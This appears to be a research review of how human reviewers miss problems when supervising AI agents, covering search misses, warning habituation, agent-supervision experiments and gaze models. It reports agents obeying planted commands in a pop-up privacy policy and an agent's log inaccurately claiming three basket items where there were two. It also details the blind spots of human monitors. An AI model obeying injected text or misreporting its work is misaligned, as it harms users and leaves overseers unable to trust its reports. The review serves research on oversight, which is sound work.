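A radiologist who finds one abnormality in an image becomes less likely to find another. Researchers have studied this in radiology for more than 50 years under the name "satisfaction of search" (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*). Cognitive scientists prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume that people stop because they are satisfied.

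*Satisfaction of Search (SOS) impacts proofreading performance* (Barach, 2018) tested the effect on typing errors. People looked for misspelled words while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Some trials had one error and others had two, an easy one such as "mjaor" and a hard one such as "mitsake". People detected errors less accurately when there were two. After finding the easy one, they reached the hard one sooner but looked at it for less time, were less likely to look back at it, and ended the trial faster.

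The experiment clearly shows that these people looked at the second error without recognising it. Barach concludes that finding the first error made the rest of the search less thorough. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, say that earlier tests of whether people generally stop searching too early gave mixed results. Their own experiment hid faint happy and angry faces in photographs of forests and found evidence that people did stop early.

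Proofreading is closer to a reviewer's work than finding faces in a forest, but a proofreader can spot "mitsake" from its spelling alone. A reviewer who unticks the protection plan on the lamp page has to understand the returns terms to see that the restocking fee is also a problem. Finding the plan might make them feel that the page is now safe, or it might make them distrust the shop and read the rest more carefully. A misspelled word gives readers little reason for that second reaction, so the typing experiment can't show which is more common.

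### Repeated warnings

People also respond less to a warning each time they see it, a process called habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (2021), a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Using brain scans, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) found in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* that the brain's response to these warnings also weakened with repetition.

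Neither result shows that people missed anything. Somebody who has already read a message has little reason to spend another 15 seconds on it, and a weaker brain response may partly reflect the same saving of effort. Skimming becomes dangerous when a familiar box contains something new. If a shopping agent asks several times for approval to pay £38 and then asks to pay £42, the request looks almost the same, and the user may give it only the two seconds that were enough for the earlier ones.

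According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like notifications they already know. They could therefore overlook a serious alert from an agent because it resembles a cookie notice or a routine permission request.

Of the causes described here, habituation applies most directly to oversight, because approval requests are already short written messages that appear repeatedly. Habituation depends on how often a person has seen the message, while the low-prevalence effect depends on how rarely there is anything to catch. The two are easy to confuse when most requests are harmless, because a user who faces many such requests is exposed to both. Either could contribute to approval fatigue.

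Warnings can still be useful, however. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (2026) tested fraud warnings in mobile payments and found that they made people take significantly longer to respond. The delay was greatest for medium-risk payments. The researchers think that people hesitate most over cases that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. A longer pause gives a user more time to notice that £42 is over the limit, but they still have to read the amount.

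## What do people miss when they supervise an agent?

In a few recent experiments, people watched an AI agent work or checked its output, and researchers counted the problems they missed. These experiments are small and many of the agents are old, but the task is much closer to a reviewer's actual job than that of the radiologists, baggage screeners and proofreaders described so far, who were not supervising AI.

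### Manipulative websites

Tang and colleagues' list of dark patterns includes the lamp page's ticked protection plan. They built 16 imitation shops, social networks and video sites, each with one manipulative design. In the first half of their study, six agents attempted a task on every site. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that used an open-source browser tool. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were commercial agents built to operate a computer.

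All six agents avoided the designs that relied on countdown timers, claims of scarcity or emotional language, but usually without recognising the manipulation. Each agent mentioned it in its written reasoning in at most six of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o, for example, avoided a product with an emotional sales pitch only because it picked the first reasonably priced item.

Agents that noticed a problem didn't always act on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both remarked that a box consenting to data sharing was already ticked, but both left it ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed an extra item in the shopping basket and went to the checkout anyway. The two commercial agents were more cautious and sometimes stopped to ask the user. Operator stopped to ask on five sites and avoided the manipulation on the other 11.

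In the second half of the study, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, so about 11 people faced each design in each condition. The researchers chose Operator because it had done best, and they didn't want people to be just correcting a weak agent. Participants supervised it by watching a recording. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

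The table lists the five designs where Operator had stopped to ask, followed by a simple average for the rest.

| Design | What the site did | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad default | Ticked a box consenting to personalised advertising | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | Worded a consent box confusingly | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure | Made subscribers agree to share personal information | 25% | 50% |
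| Hidden information | Put a data-sharing clause deep in a scrolling box of terms | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | Demanded an account before the user could comment | 40% | 25% |
| Other 11 designs | Various | 90% | 98% |

The paper's text says that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, but its results table shows an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. In the remaining two, forced registration and a claim that many other people had bought a product, people avoided the manipulation less often when supervising.

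The 98% in the last row is also a poor measure of human oversight. If the recordings matched Operator's behaviour in the first half, the agent had already avoided those 11 manipulations, and the supervisor only had to let the recording play. The other five designs are a better test of what people add. On those, supervision raised average avoidance from 33% to 54%, but people still let nearly half of the manipulations through.

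The figures for single designs are rough because each comes from few people. The drop for forced registration is consistent with 4 of 10 people working alone and 3 of 12 supervising, so one or two people could account for it. The rise for the ticked box is consistent with 4 of 12 people working alone and 8 of 10 supervising, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Avoidance is also an imperfect measure of noticing. People could avoid forced registration, forced disclosure or the hidden clause only by skipping the task, so somebody who knowingly created an account to comment counted as a failure. Some participants regarded registration as normal. Somebody who bought a different product because they liked the brand counted as a success, and personal preference was the most common explanation for avoiding a manipulation when people worked alone.

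Two thirds of supervisors let through the clause deep in the terms, the closest match to the lamp page's restocking fee. One participant described looking for anything that "jumps out", which can catch a large warning but is likely to miss a clause in a long block of text.

### Noticing less while avoiding more

After each task, the researchers explained what deceptive design meant and asked participants whether they had seen any. Participants answered "No" for 59% of tasks when they worked alone and 66% when they supervised an agent. With 176 answers in each condition, that is a difference of about 12 answers, which could be chance, but the interviews suggest a reason for it.

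People who supervise an agent can focus so narrowly on one stream of events that they miss things outside it. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had looked only at the single tab the agent opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised that they might be too small. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

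The layout of the screen probably made this worse. Participants watched a split screen, with the agent's plan as text in one panel and its actions on the page in the other. Eight people described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. The display also showed the agent's actions but not its reasons, which 13 people had to guess. While working out why Operator had picked a product, they had less attention for the page it came from.

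Supervisors noticed fewer tricks but avoided more of them, partly because Operator did much of the avoiding. Supervisors were also cautious in ways that didn't require them to identify the trick. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and they almost always checked its work when it asked for confirmation.

Participants in this experiment also lost nothing by skipping a task on an imitation website, whereas someone who wants a desk lamp has a reason to let the purchase go ahead. The benefit of supervision may therefore be smaller in real use. But real users can often take over the browser and untick a box, which people watching a recording could not do.

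The evidence for tunnelling is only moderately strong. It comes from what people said afterwards, without eye tracking, so some may have seen the other products and forgotten them. Supervisors may also have reported fewer manipulations because an agent that avoids a trick gives them less reason to think about it.

If the explanation is right, supervisors are most likely to miss things the agent leaves alone. On the lamp page, their eyes would follow the agent to the "Buy now" button, and the agent would do nothing to draw them to the ticked protection plan. The 80% for the ticked box in the experiment is not reassuring, because Operator seems to have drawn attention to the problem by pausing, and an agent that carried on would not give its supervisor that cue.

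### Ordinary mistakes on ordinary websites

Supervisors also have to catch an agent's own mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company three web tasks to run at the same time. The employees used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that displays an agent's plan, actions and screenshots and lets the user step in.

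| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to a basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all of a recipe site's tuna appetisers | 10 | 5 |
| Compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two people noticed this, one because it appeared in the system's output and the other because they happened to be watching.

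In the one failed pizza task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items, and the participant read this and believed it, but the basket contained two. The log is also an output of the agent, so it can be wrong in the same way as the result.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then asked 12 people, eight of them from the first group, to judge whether finished answers were correct. When people accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a right answer, because an agent can visit sensible sites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price. Some people also believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed relevant information.

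Running three tasks at once presumably made these misses more likely. But most participants said they would want to do other things while an agent worked and then review the result, so the divided attention in the test may be realistic.

### Code that passes its checks

These web studies show that people miss problems, but they don't follow each review closely enough to show where it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed reviews this closely with 36 people who could program in Python. Each person used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct for one task, visibly failed the supplied checks for another, and had a silent defect (an error the checks didn't catch) for the third.

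The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. Before submitting their work, participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, and question the agent.

One task was to add up the charges on members' accounts. The code should have subtracted refunds, but it ignored them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this. Entering a £20 charge and a £20 refund for the same member would, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would give £20.

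The study produced 71 usable results for tasks with a silent defect, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). The researchers used the participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each check got:

| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
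| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

According to the paper's text, the other two fixes came from inspecting and editing the code, but one figure caption attributes one of them to a generic check.

By far the most common failure was checking the code without testing anything relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, people's extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an example they already had or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five other tasks, they tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect. A company that recorded only whether its reviewers had tested the code would have missed this problem, because they had done so in 65 of the 71 tasks.

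In another five programming tasks, the person misread evidence that was on the screen, much as someone can look at a tumour and not see it. These misreadings accounted for far fewer misses than checking irrelevant things did.

In the formula for catching a problem, the first factor is one here because the code was always displayed. If producing revealing evidence counts as "looked at", the remaining factors are 49% (35 of 71), 86% and 87%, which multiply to 37%, or 26 of 71. These figures all come from the same tasks, so the calculation doesn't combine factors from different experiments. But the faulty line was also in the editor throughout, so somebody may have read it without seeing what was wrong. The calculation would count that as a failure to look when it was a failure to recognise.

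Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. Success varied at least as much by defect. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts but an error in merging class times in only 1 of 12, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

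Participants in the experiment reviewed code that the agent had written, but they didn't have to find hidden or misleading passages in what the agent had read. A successful injection might leave a reviewer in a similar position, with a plausible result and no warning, but the study didn't measure how often people would catch one.

### Confidence, effort and gaze

People who missed a silent defect were usually confident that their code was right. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when people missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. In the second, the averages were 3.94 and 4.22. These differences are too small for a manager to use reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

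Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings were not reliably more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones.

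They also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. This doesn't prove that taking more time would help, because anyone who finds a defect then needs time to fix it. Finding one may also make people feel that they were thorough. They spent a larger share of their time not typing in these tasks (62% compared with 43%). They may have been reading or thinking, but there could be other explanations.

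Dissanayake and colleagues hoped that eye movements might be a more direct sign of good oversight, so participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze. But the rate of fixations didn't reliably separate tasks where people fixed the silent defect from tasks where they missed it. People made about 147 fixations a minute in the tasks they got right and 167 in the tasks they got wrong, but among the 16 people who had one of each, the rate was about seven a minute higher in the task they got right. How often and how far people's eyes jumped didn't reliably separate the two outcomes either, and nor did measures of heart rate and breathing from a watch.

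This is good evidence against a simple alarm that goes off when a reviewer's eyes seem inattentive. It is less relevant to eye tracking that records which words someone looks at, because the measures reported here describe eye movements over a whole task and can't show whether anyone looked at the faulty line.

### What happens after people see a failure

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but their checks became more relevant, and the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%.

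Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had expected all three to pass, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since everyone had already done three similar tasks. Average confidence barely changed, even though participants had just seen evidence that it could be misplaced.

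The results may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in everyday work, where they seldom get such prompt feedback. Silent defects were also common, appearing in a third of the tasks. If an agent makes such errors much less often, the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

Visible failures had a less consistent effect. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one that visibly failed its checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful, until a success restores their trust.

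That is plausible, but the 11 tasks came from just six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. Fading alertness also wouldn't explain such a large drop. People who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects. If a failure made people alert and the alertness then faded, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. A correct task may have given them false reassurance, or those six people may have been less skilled or less lucky.

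Overall, reviewers were no better at catching defects after a visible failure than before one. The paper reports a catch rate of 40% after the failure, although its two subgroups add up to 13 of 35, or 37%. Either way, the evidence doesn't support relying on an agent's occasional obvious mistakes to keep its reviewers alert.

### How developers review agents at work

Interviews can show which checks people choose when no experimenter is present. The 17 developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues in July and August 2025 described four kinds of oversight. They set limits and wrote standing instructions before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it, monitored it as it worked, and reviewed the result.

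Most of the developers never looked for the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did usually just glanced at it. The researchers think this is because the developers had split their projects into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. One developer also said that an agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly a tenth of the time and sounded confident anyway, which makes live commentary less useful as a check.

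The developers talked most about reviewing finished code, which they found hard because they hadn't written it. They also had to review it again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else. How much they read depended on what the code was for. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

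To keep up, developers used four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

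The interviews didn't measure how many errors people missed by taking these shortcuts, but the experiments give reasons to worry about all four. People who accepted wrong answers from Magentic-UI usually justified this by saying that its process was reasonable. Every silent defect in the Python study passed the supplied checks. People who skim remember main ideas better than details, and the least skilled programmers fixed the fewest defects.

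Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that reviewers need shortcuts for choosing what to check, because agents will always produce too much for a person to follow completely. This seems right, so the choice of shortcut matters. Glancing at the plan and running a test written for a specific requirement both save reading time, but the test is more likely to expose an error.

People also don't always realise that they have stopped checking. Before the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. Others realised only later that they had accepted something without checking it. One became more careful after finding that an AI had cited a nonexistent article.

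Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about long ones, where monitoring during the work would matter more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to assess actions as they happen. One obstacle to this proposal is that people may not watch, as the developers' habits show. Another is that those who do watch may see only what the agent is doing, as the attentional tunnelling reported by Tang and colleagues suggests.

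### Vetting the pages an agent reads

None of these participants had to check an agent's input for text that might mislead it. The manipulative websites were the closest case, but they were designed to manipulate people, and nobody was looking for instructions to an AI. A brief search of arXiv and the web found no experiment in which people vet the pages an agent reads, beforehand or while it works. One may exist, but for now we don't know what share of visible injections a reviewer would catch.

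The nearest substitute is *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which studied people who did the tasks themselves. It used altered copies of real websites, including those of airlines, car rental firms and health services. In one version, a privacy policy popped up before the user could finish the task. The policy contained malicious commands and wording that made it seem legitimate to collect sensitive data the task didn't need.

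The 39 participants used an invented person's details, and the researchers told them to avoid privacy violations. Thirty-eight accepted the policy. The researchers also tested six agents on the same pages. Operator carried out the planted commands in 18% of cases, and an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 74%.

The paper concludes that supervision by users can't guarantee safety. That may well be true, but the 38 acceptances are weak evidence for it. Nobody in the study was supervising an agent or had been asked to check the policy for commands, and people routinely accept privacy policies without reading them. The result shows that a person absorbed in a task will probably let such text through, but not whether a reviewer looking for it would find it.

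A direct test would give reviewers a mix of clean pages and pages with planted text, and ask them to decide which an agent could safely read. The planted text would need to include obvious commands as well as instructions that blend in with the page, like a customer review recommending the £65 lamp. The test would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every planted instruction by rejecting every page.

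## Can reading research predict what a reviewer will miss?

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers catch text planted in the pages an agent reads, so a reliable forecast would be useful. Reading researchers have models that predict where people look, at the scale of single words, paragraphs and whole screens. These models can help estimate the "looked at" factor in the formula for catching a problem, but they help much less with the "recognised" factor.

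### Word by word

Sharp vision covers only about two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link* explains that readers therefore have to look directly at most of the words in a text. Word-level models predict which words readers look at and for how long.

The best known is E-Z Reader. Its main inputs are how common each word is, how predictable it is from the words before it, and how far its letters are from the point of fixation. It assumes that people attend to one word at a time, in steps that *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading* describes:

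1. The reader checks whether the word is familiar.
2. Completing that check starts the preparation of an eye movement to the next word.
3. The reader finishes identifying the current word, and attention moves on, often before the eyes do.

If the reader then finishes the familiarity check on the next word early enough, the eyes skip that word. This is why people skip so many short, common words.

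*Prediction in reading* gives the model's current settings. The familiarity check takes, on average, this many milliseconds:

124 − 11.1 × ln(frequency) − 76 × predictability

Frequency is how often the word occurs per million words of print. Predictability is the share of people who can guess the word from the text before it. If "restocking" occurs once per million words and nobody would guess it, its check takes 124 milliseconds, because ln(1) is zero. If "fee" occurs 20 times per million and half of people would guess it after "restocking", its check takes 124 − 33 − 38 = 53 milliseconds. In the model, readers also sometimes guess a word outright, with a probability equal to its predictability, so half the time the check on "fee" would take no time.

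SWIFT, the main rival, spreads attention over several words at once and moves the eyes on an internal timer that difficult words can delay. In *Eyettention II*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared both models with a neural network they trained on eye-tracking recordings. The table shows how closely each model's predictions matched real eye movements, for English sentences and readers not in the network's training data. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

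| Compared with a real reader | Where the eyes landed | How long they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Another real reader | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Eyettention II | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The network's predictions matched readers better than the readers matched each other. A prediction can do this by following a typical path, because real readers each depart from that path in their own way. The match therefore doesn't show that the network could predict what a particular person would do. Given all of a reader's earlier fixations, the network assigned a probability of only about 13% on average to the word the reader looked at next.

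A more basic limitation for oversight is that the people in the recordings read single sentences, averaging about 11 words in the English set, and had no long page to abandon. The models predict how someone reads a sentence they have reached, but the main risk with the restocking fee is that the reviewer never reaches it.

### Leaving a paragraph

Satisficing offers a reason why readers abandon a paragraph, but no way to calculate when they will. López-Orozco, Guérin-Dugué and Lemaire (2012), in *Continue or Stop Reading?*, worked out a rule for this in one situation. They showed 22 people pairs of paragraphs, each about 30 words long, and asked which better fitted a topic such as "mountain tourism". People often stopped partway through a paragraph because they already knew the answer.

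The rule has two inputs. One is the number of fixations the reader has made on the current paragraph. The other is the gap between how well the previous paragraph matches the topic and how well the words read so far match it. The researchers scored these matches with software that treats words as similar if they tend to occur in similar contexts. The rule predicts that the reader will leave as soon as:

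gap > 1.768 − 0.090 × number of fixations

The gap has to exceed 0.87 after 10 fixations but only 0.42 after 15, because by then the reader has seen enough to trust a smaller difference.

Suppose a reviewer has "desk lamp under £40" in mind. The lamp page's opening paragraph matches that phrase at 0.75, and a paragraph about returns matches it at 0.10. The gap is 0.65, so the rule predicts that the reviewer will leave at the 13th fixation, probably before reaching a fee in the last line.

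On data the researchers had held back, the rule's prediction was off by 6.6 fixations on average, compared with 11.5 for the best rule that stopped at random. That is a clear improvement, but in a 30-word paragraph, an error of six or seven fixations could easily make the prediction wrong about whether the reader reaches the last sentence.

The rule also can't be applied unchanged to the lamp page. Its threshold falls below zero at the 20th fixation, so it predicts that every reader will have left by then, even in a 200-word paragraph. The participants were also looking for relevance, while a reviewer may be looking for "anything the user didn't ask for". Someone looking for relevance would do well to abandon a paragraph unrelated to lamps, but that paragraph may be the one the reviewer needs to read.

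### Connecting eye movements to comprehension

Neither kind of model forecasts what the reader will understand or remember. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, attempt this with a simulated reader that tries to understand as much as possible for the least time and effort. It makes decisions at three levels:

- Within a word, it chooses which letters to look at until it is confident what the word is. Common and predictable words need less evidence.
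- Within a sentence, it moves to the next word, skips ahead, goes back or stops. It tends to skip words it can predict, and to go back when the words so far don't fit together.
- Within a text, it continues, rereads an earlier sentence or stops. Its memory is limited, so it keeps mainly the statements that seem important or fit with the rest.

The researchers trained each level by trial and error, with rewards for comprehension and penalties for time and eye movements. The simulated reader learned behaviors such as skipping short words without having them programmed in. Its output includes a path through the text and an estimate of what the reader will recall.

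Many of the model's averages were close to people's. Each extra letter added about 14 milliseconds to the time both spent on a word. People who knew the subject recalled 45% of a text's statements, and the model recalled 47%. With little prior knowledge, people recalled 34% and the model 31%. The model was less accurate on other effects. For example, predictability shortened its gaze nearly three times as much as it shortened people's.

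Bai and colleagues also had 39 people read texts under time limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. With 90 seconds instead of 30, people skipped fewer words (31% rather than 39%), answered more multiple-choice questions correctly (83% rather than 59%) and went back over the text much more often. The model's results changed in the same directions.

When the researchers gave the simulated reader unlimited memory, it understood and recalled far more than people do. This supports their view that forgetting is part of normal reading, so a reviewer could read about the restocking fee and forget it before the agent asks for approval.

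This is probably the most promising reading model for oversight because it covers both looking and remembering. But it models reading for general comprehension, and a reviewer who understands the page can still miss a charge. To predict a review, researchers would need to reward the simulated reader for finding unwanted charges or instructions, and nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way would behave like a reviewer.

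### Saliency maps for screens

A saliency map estimates how likely people are to look at each part of a screen, based on an image of it. Unlike the word-level models, it accounts for layout, pictures and buttons.

The main source of data is *UEyes* (Jiang, Leiva and colleagues, 2024), a set of eye-tracking recordings of 62 people looking at 1,980 screenshots of web pages, desktop programs, mobile apps and posters. Each person saw 324 screenshots, so about ten people saw each one. People looked most at the upper left, and more at text than at images.

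The conditions were very different from those of a review. Participants saw each screenshot for seven seconds, could not scroll, and had no task beyond imagining themselves in a matching real-life situation. A person reading 250 words a minute can read about 29 words in seven seconds. The recordings therefore show what attracts people's attention when they first see a screen, but not whether they would read the ninth paragraph of the returns terms.

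Training a model on such recordings takes time and data, which a general-purpose AI model would save if it could forecast gaze without that training. In *UIGaze*, Song, Lee and Seo (2026) tested nine such models on all 1,980 screens. They asked each model to list 30 to 50 points where people would look, blurred the points into a map, and compared it with the recorded gaze. The table shows the correlation between the two maps for five of the models. A correlation of 1 means the maps have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

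| Model | First second | First 3 seconds | All 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Even the best result, a correlation of 0.41, accounts for about 17% of the variation in where people looked (0.41 squared). Song and colleagues suggest that the models pick out what is important on a screen, which people find only after exploring the screen for a few seconds. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

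UI-TARS did worst of the nine over seven seconds, although its developers built it specifically to operate screens. A model evidently doesn't need to predict where people look in order to choose which button to click. But the test may also understate UI-TARS's ability, since a model trained to choose one action at a time might be bad at listing 50 gaze points for reasons unrelated to attention. Either way, a developer can't assume that an agent can predict which parts of a page its supervisor has seen.

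Models trained on gaze recordings do much better, though it is hard to tell by exactly how much. Song and colleagues quote a score of 0.88 for one of them, but that score is an AUC, which measures how well a map separates the points people looked at from the points they didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a correlation of about zero, so 0.88 and 0.41 aren't on the same scale. The team's longer paper, *UEyes* (Jiang, Leiva and colleagues, 2023), also reports correlations, and Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVAM*, provide more recent ones:

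| Method | Trained on UEyes? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GBVS, which uses only brightness, colour and the direction of edges | No | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.41 |
| UMSI++, in the longer UEyes paper | Yes | 0.83 |
| UMSI++, in *OpenVAM* | Yes | 0.67 |
| OpenVAM's best version | Yes | 0.74 |

UMSI++ has two scores because the two papers tested it differently. The 0.83 comes from 108 screens that the researchers kept out of training, while GPT-5.4's figure covers all 1,980. The gap between GPT-5.4 and the trained models is still too large for these differences to explain easily. Six of the nine general-purpose models also scored below GBVS, a method that predates modern neural networks, although here too the sets of screens were different.

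The trained models' most common mistake was predicting that people would look at something they ignored. According to the longer UEyes paper, the models have trouble distinguishing areas that contain information from areas that attract attention. Predicting attention where there was none is the more dangerous kind of error for oversight, because it would lead somebody to assume that a reviewer had looked at the protection plan when they hadn't.

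### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether the agent should buy the lamp, and the restocking fee is stated in the last sentence of the ninth paragraph on the lamp page. All the probabilities below are invented.

Reviewers open the page in 90% of cases, so "displayed" is 0.9. Half of the reviewers who open it scroll down to the returns terms, and 40% of those read as far as the last sentence, so "looked at" is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Half of the reviewers who read that sentence recognise that the fee matters, and 80% of those stop the purchase.

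| Situation | Displayed | Looked at | Recognised | Acted on | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Reviewer reads every word | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Reviewer reads every word, but less attentively | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Browser never displays the sentence | 0 | – | – | – | 0% |

Reading everything would raise the catch rate from 7% to 36% if the other factors stayed the same. But "recognised" could drop if a company required everybody to read that far, because the few people who reach the ninth paragraph in an ordinary review are probably the most careful ones, and the requirement would add less interested readers. The third row shows the effect of a drop to 0.3.

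If the browser never displays the sentence, predicting where the reviewer will look is irrelevant. Software can usually determine whether a sentence is displayed from the page's code and style rules, so this first factor is often the easiest to predict and needs no reading research.

The ordinary review also shows that a gaze forecast can be useful when the last two factors are unknown. Only 18% of reviewers look at the sentence (0.9 × 0.2), so at least 82% must miss it, however good they are at recognising problems. If the true value for "looked at" were 0.4, twice the estimate, at least 64% would still miss it. A rough forecast can therefore be enough to establish that most people will miss a passage. But if the forecast is that everyone will look at the protection plan, we still don't know whether anyone will object to it. And, as with the £42 total, a reviewer who misses a passage may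 still catch its effect somewhere else.

### What an average reader misses

Predicting what people miss when they do read the text requires a different kind of evidence. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026) asked 77 students to read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication", where the verb should be "is". Each sentence disappeared before a question appeared. Most questions were about the content, but after these sentences the question was "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?"

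The students answered "yes" for only 22% of the sentences with an error. They also answered "yes" for 8.5% of the correct sentences, so not all of that 22% was real detection. But they did know the rule. When the researchers gave 28 of them one of the incorrect sentences on paper and asked whether it was grammatical, 20 found the mistake.

When the students missed an error, their eye movements were almost the same as for a correct sentence, except that they spent about 20 milliseconds longer around the verb. The researchers attribute this to the plural verb being harder to predict. Catching an error added about 750 milliseconds to their reading time for the whole sentence. The latest version of E-Z Reader predicts this pattern because it assumes that grammar affects eye movements only when the reader fails to fit a word into the sentence.

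So a model could forecast these students' eye movements almost perfectly and still not predict that most of them would miss the error. A recording of their gaze would have been more informative, because a long pause suggested that a student had noticed the error. This may not hold for code review, where overall measures of gaze didn't reliably distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it.

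Catch rates also depend heavily on the type of mistake. The same students rejected 70% of sentences made implausible by a missing word, such as "Tom tossed the ball his dog". *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* found similar variation among errors that occur naturally in everyday texts, and noted that the main models of eye movements don't account for it. To predict what an average reviewer will miss, researchers would need catch rates for the things that matter in oversight, such as preselected charges, false prices and instructions to an AI.

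### One reviewer on one page

A company might want to know whether the employee who just approved a purchase had noticed the restocking fee. This is harder to predict than the average share of reviewers who notice it. If that average is 7%, every reviewer might have a 7% chance of catching the fee, or seven in 100 might always catch it and the rest never. In the second case, no individual reviewer has a 7% chance.

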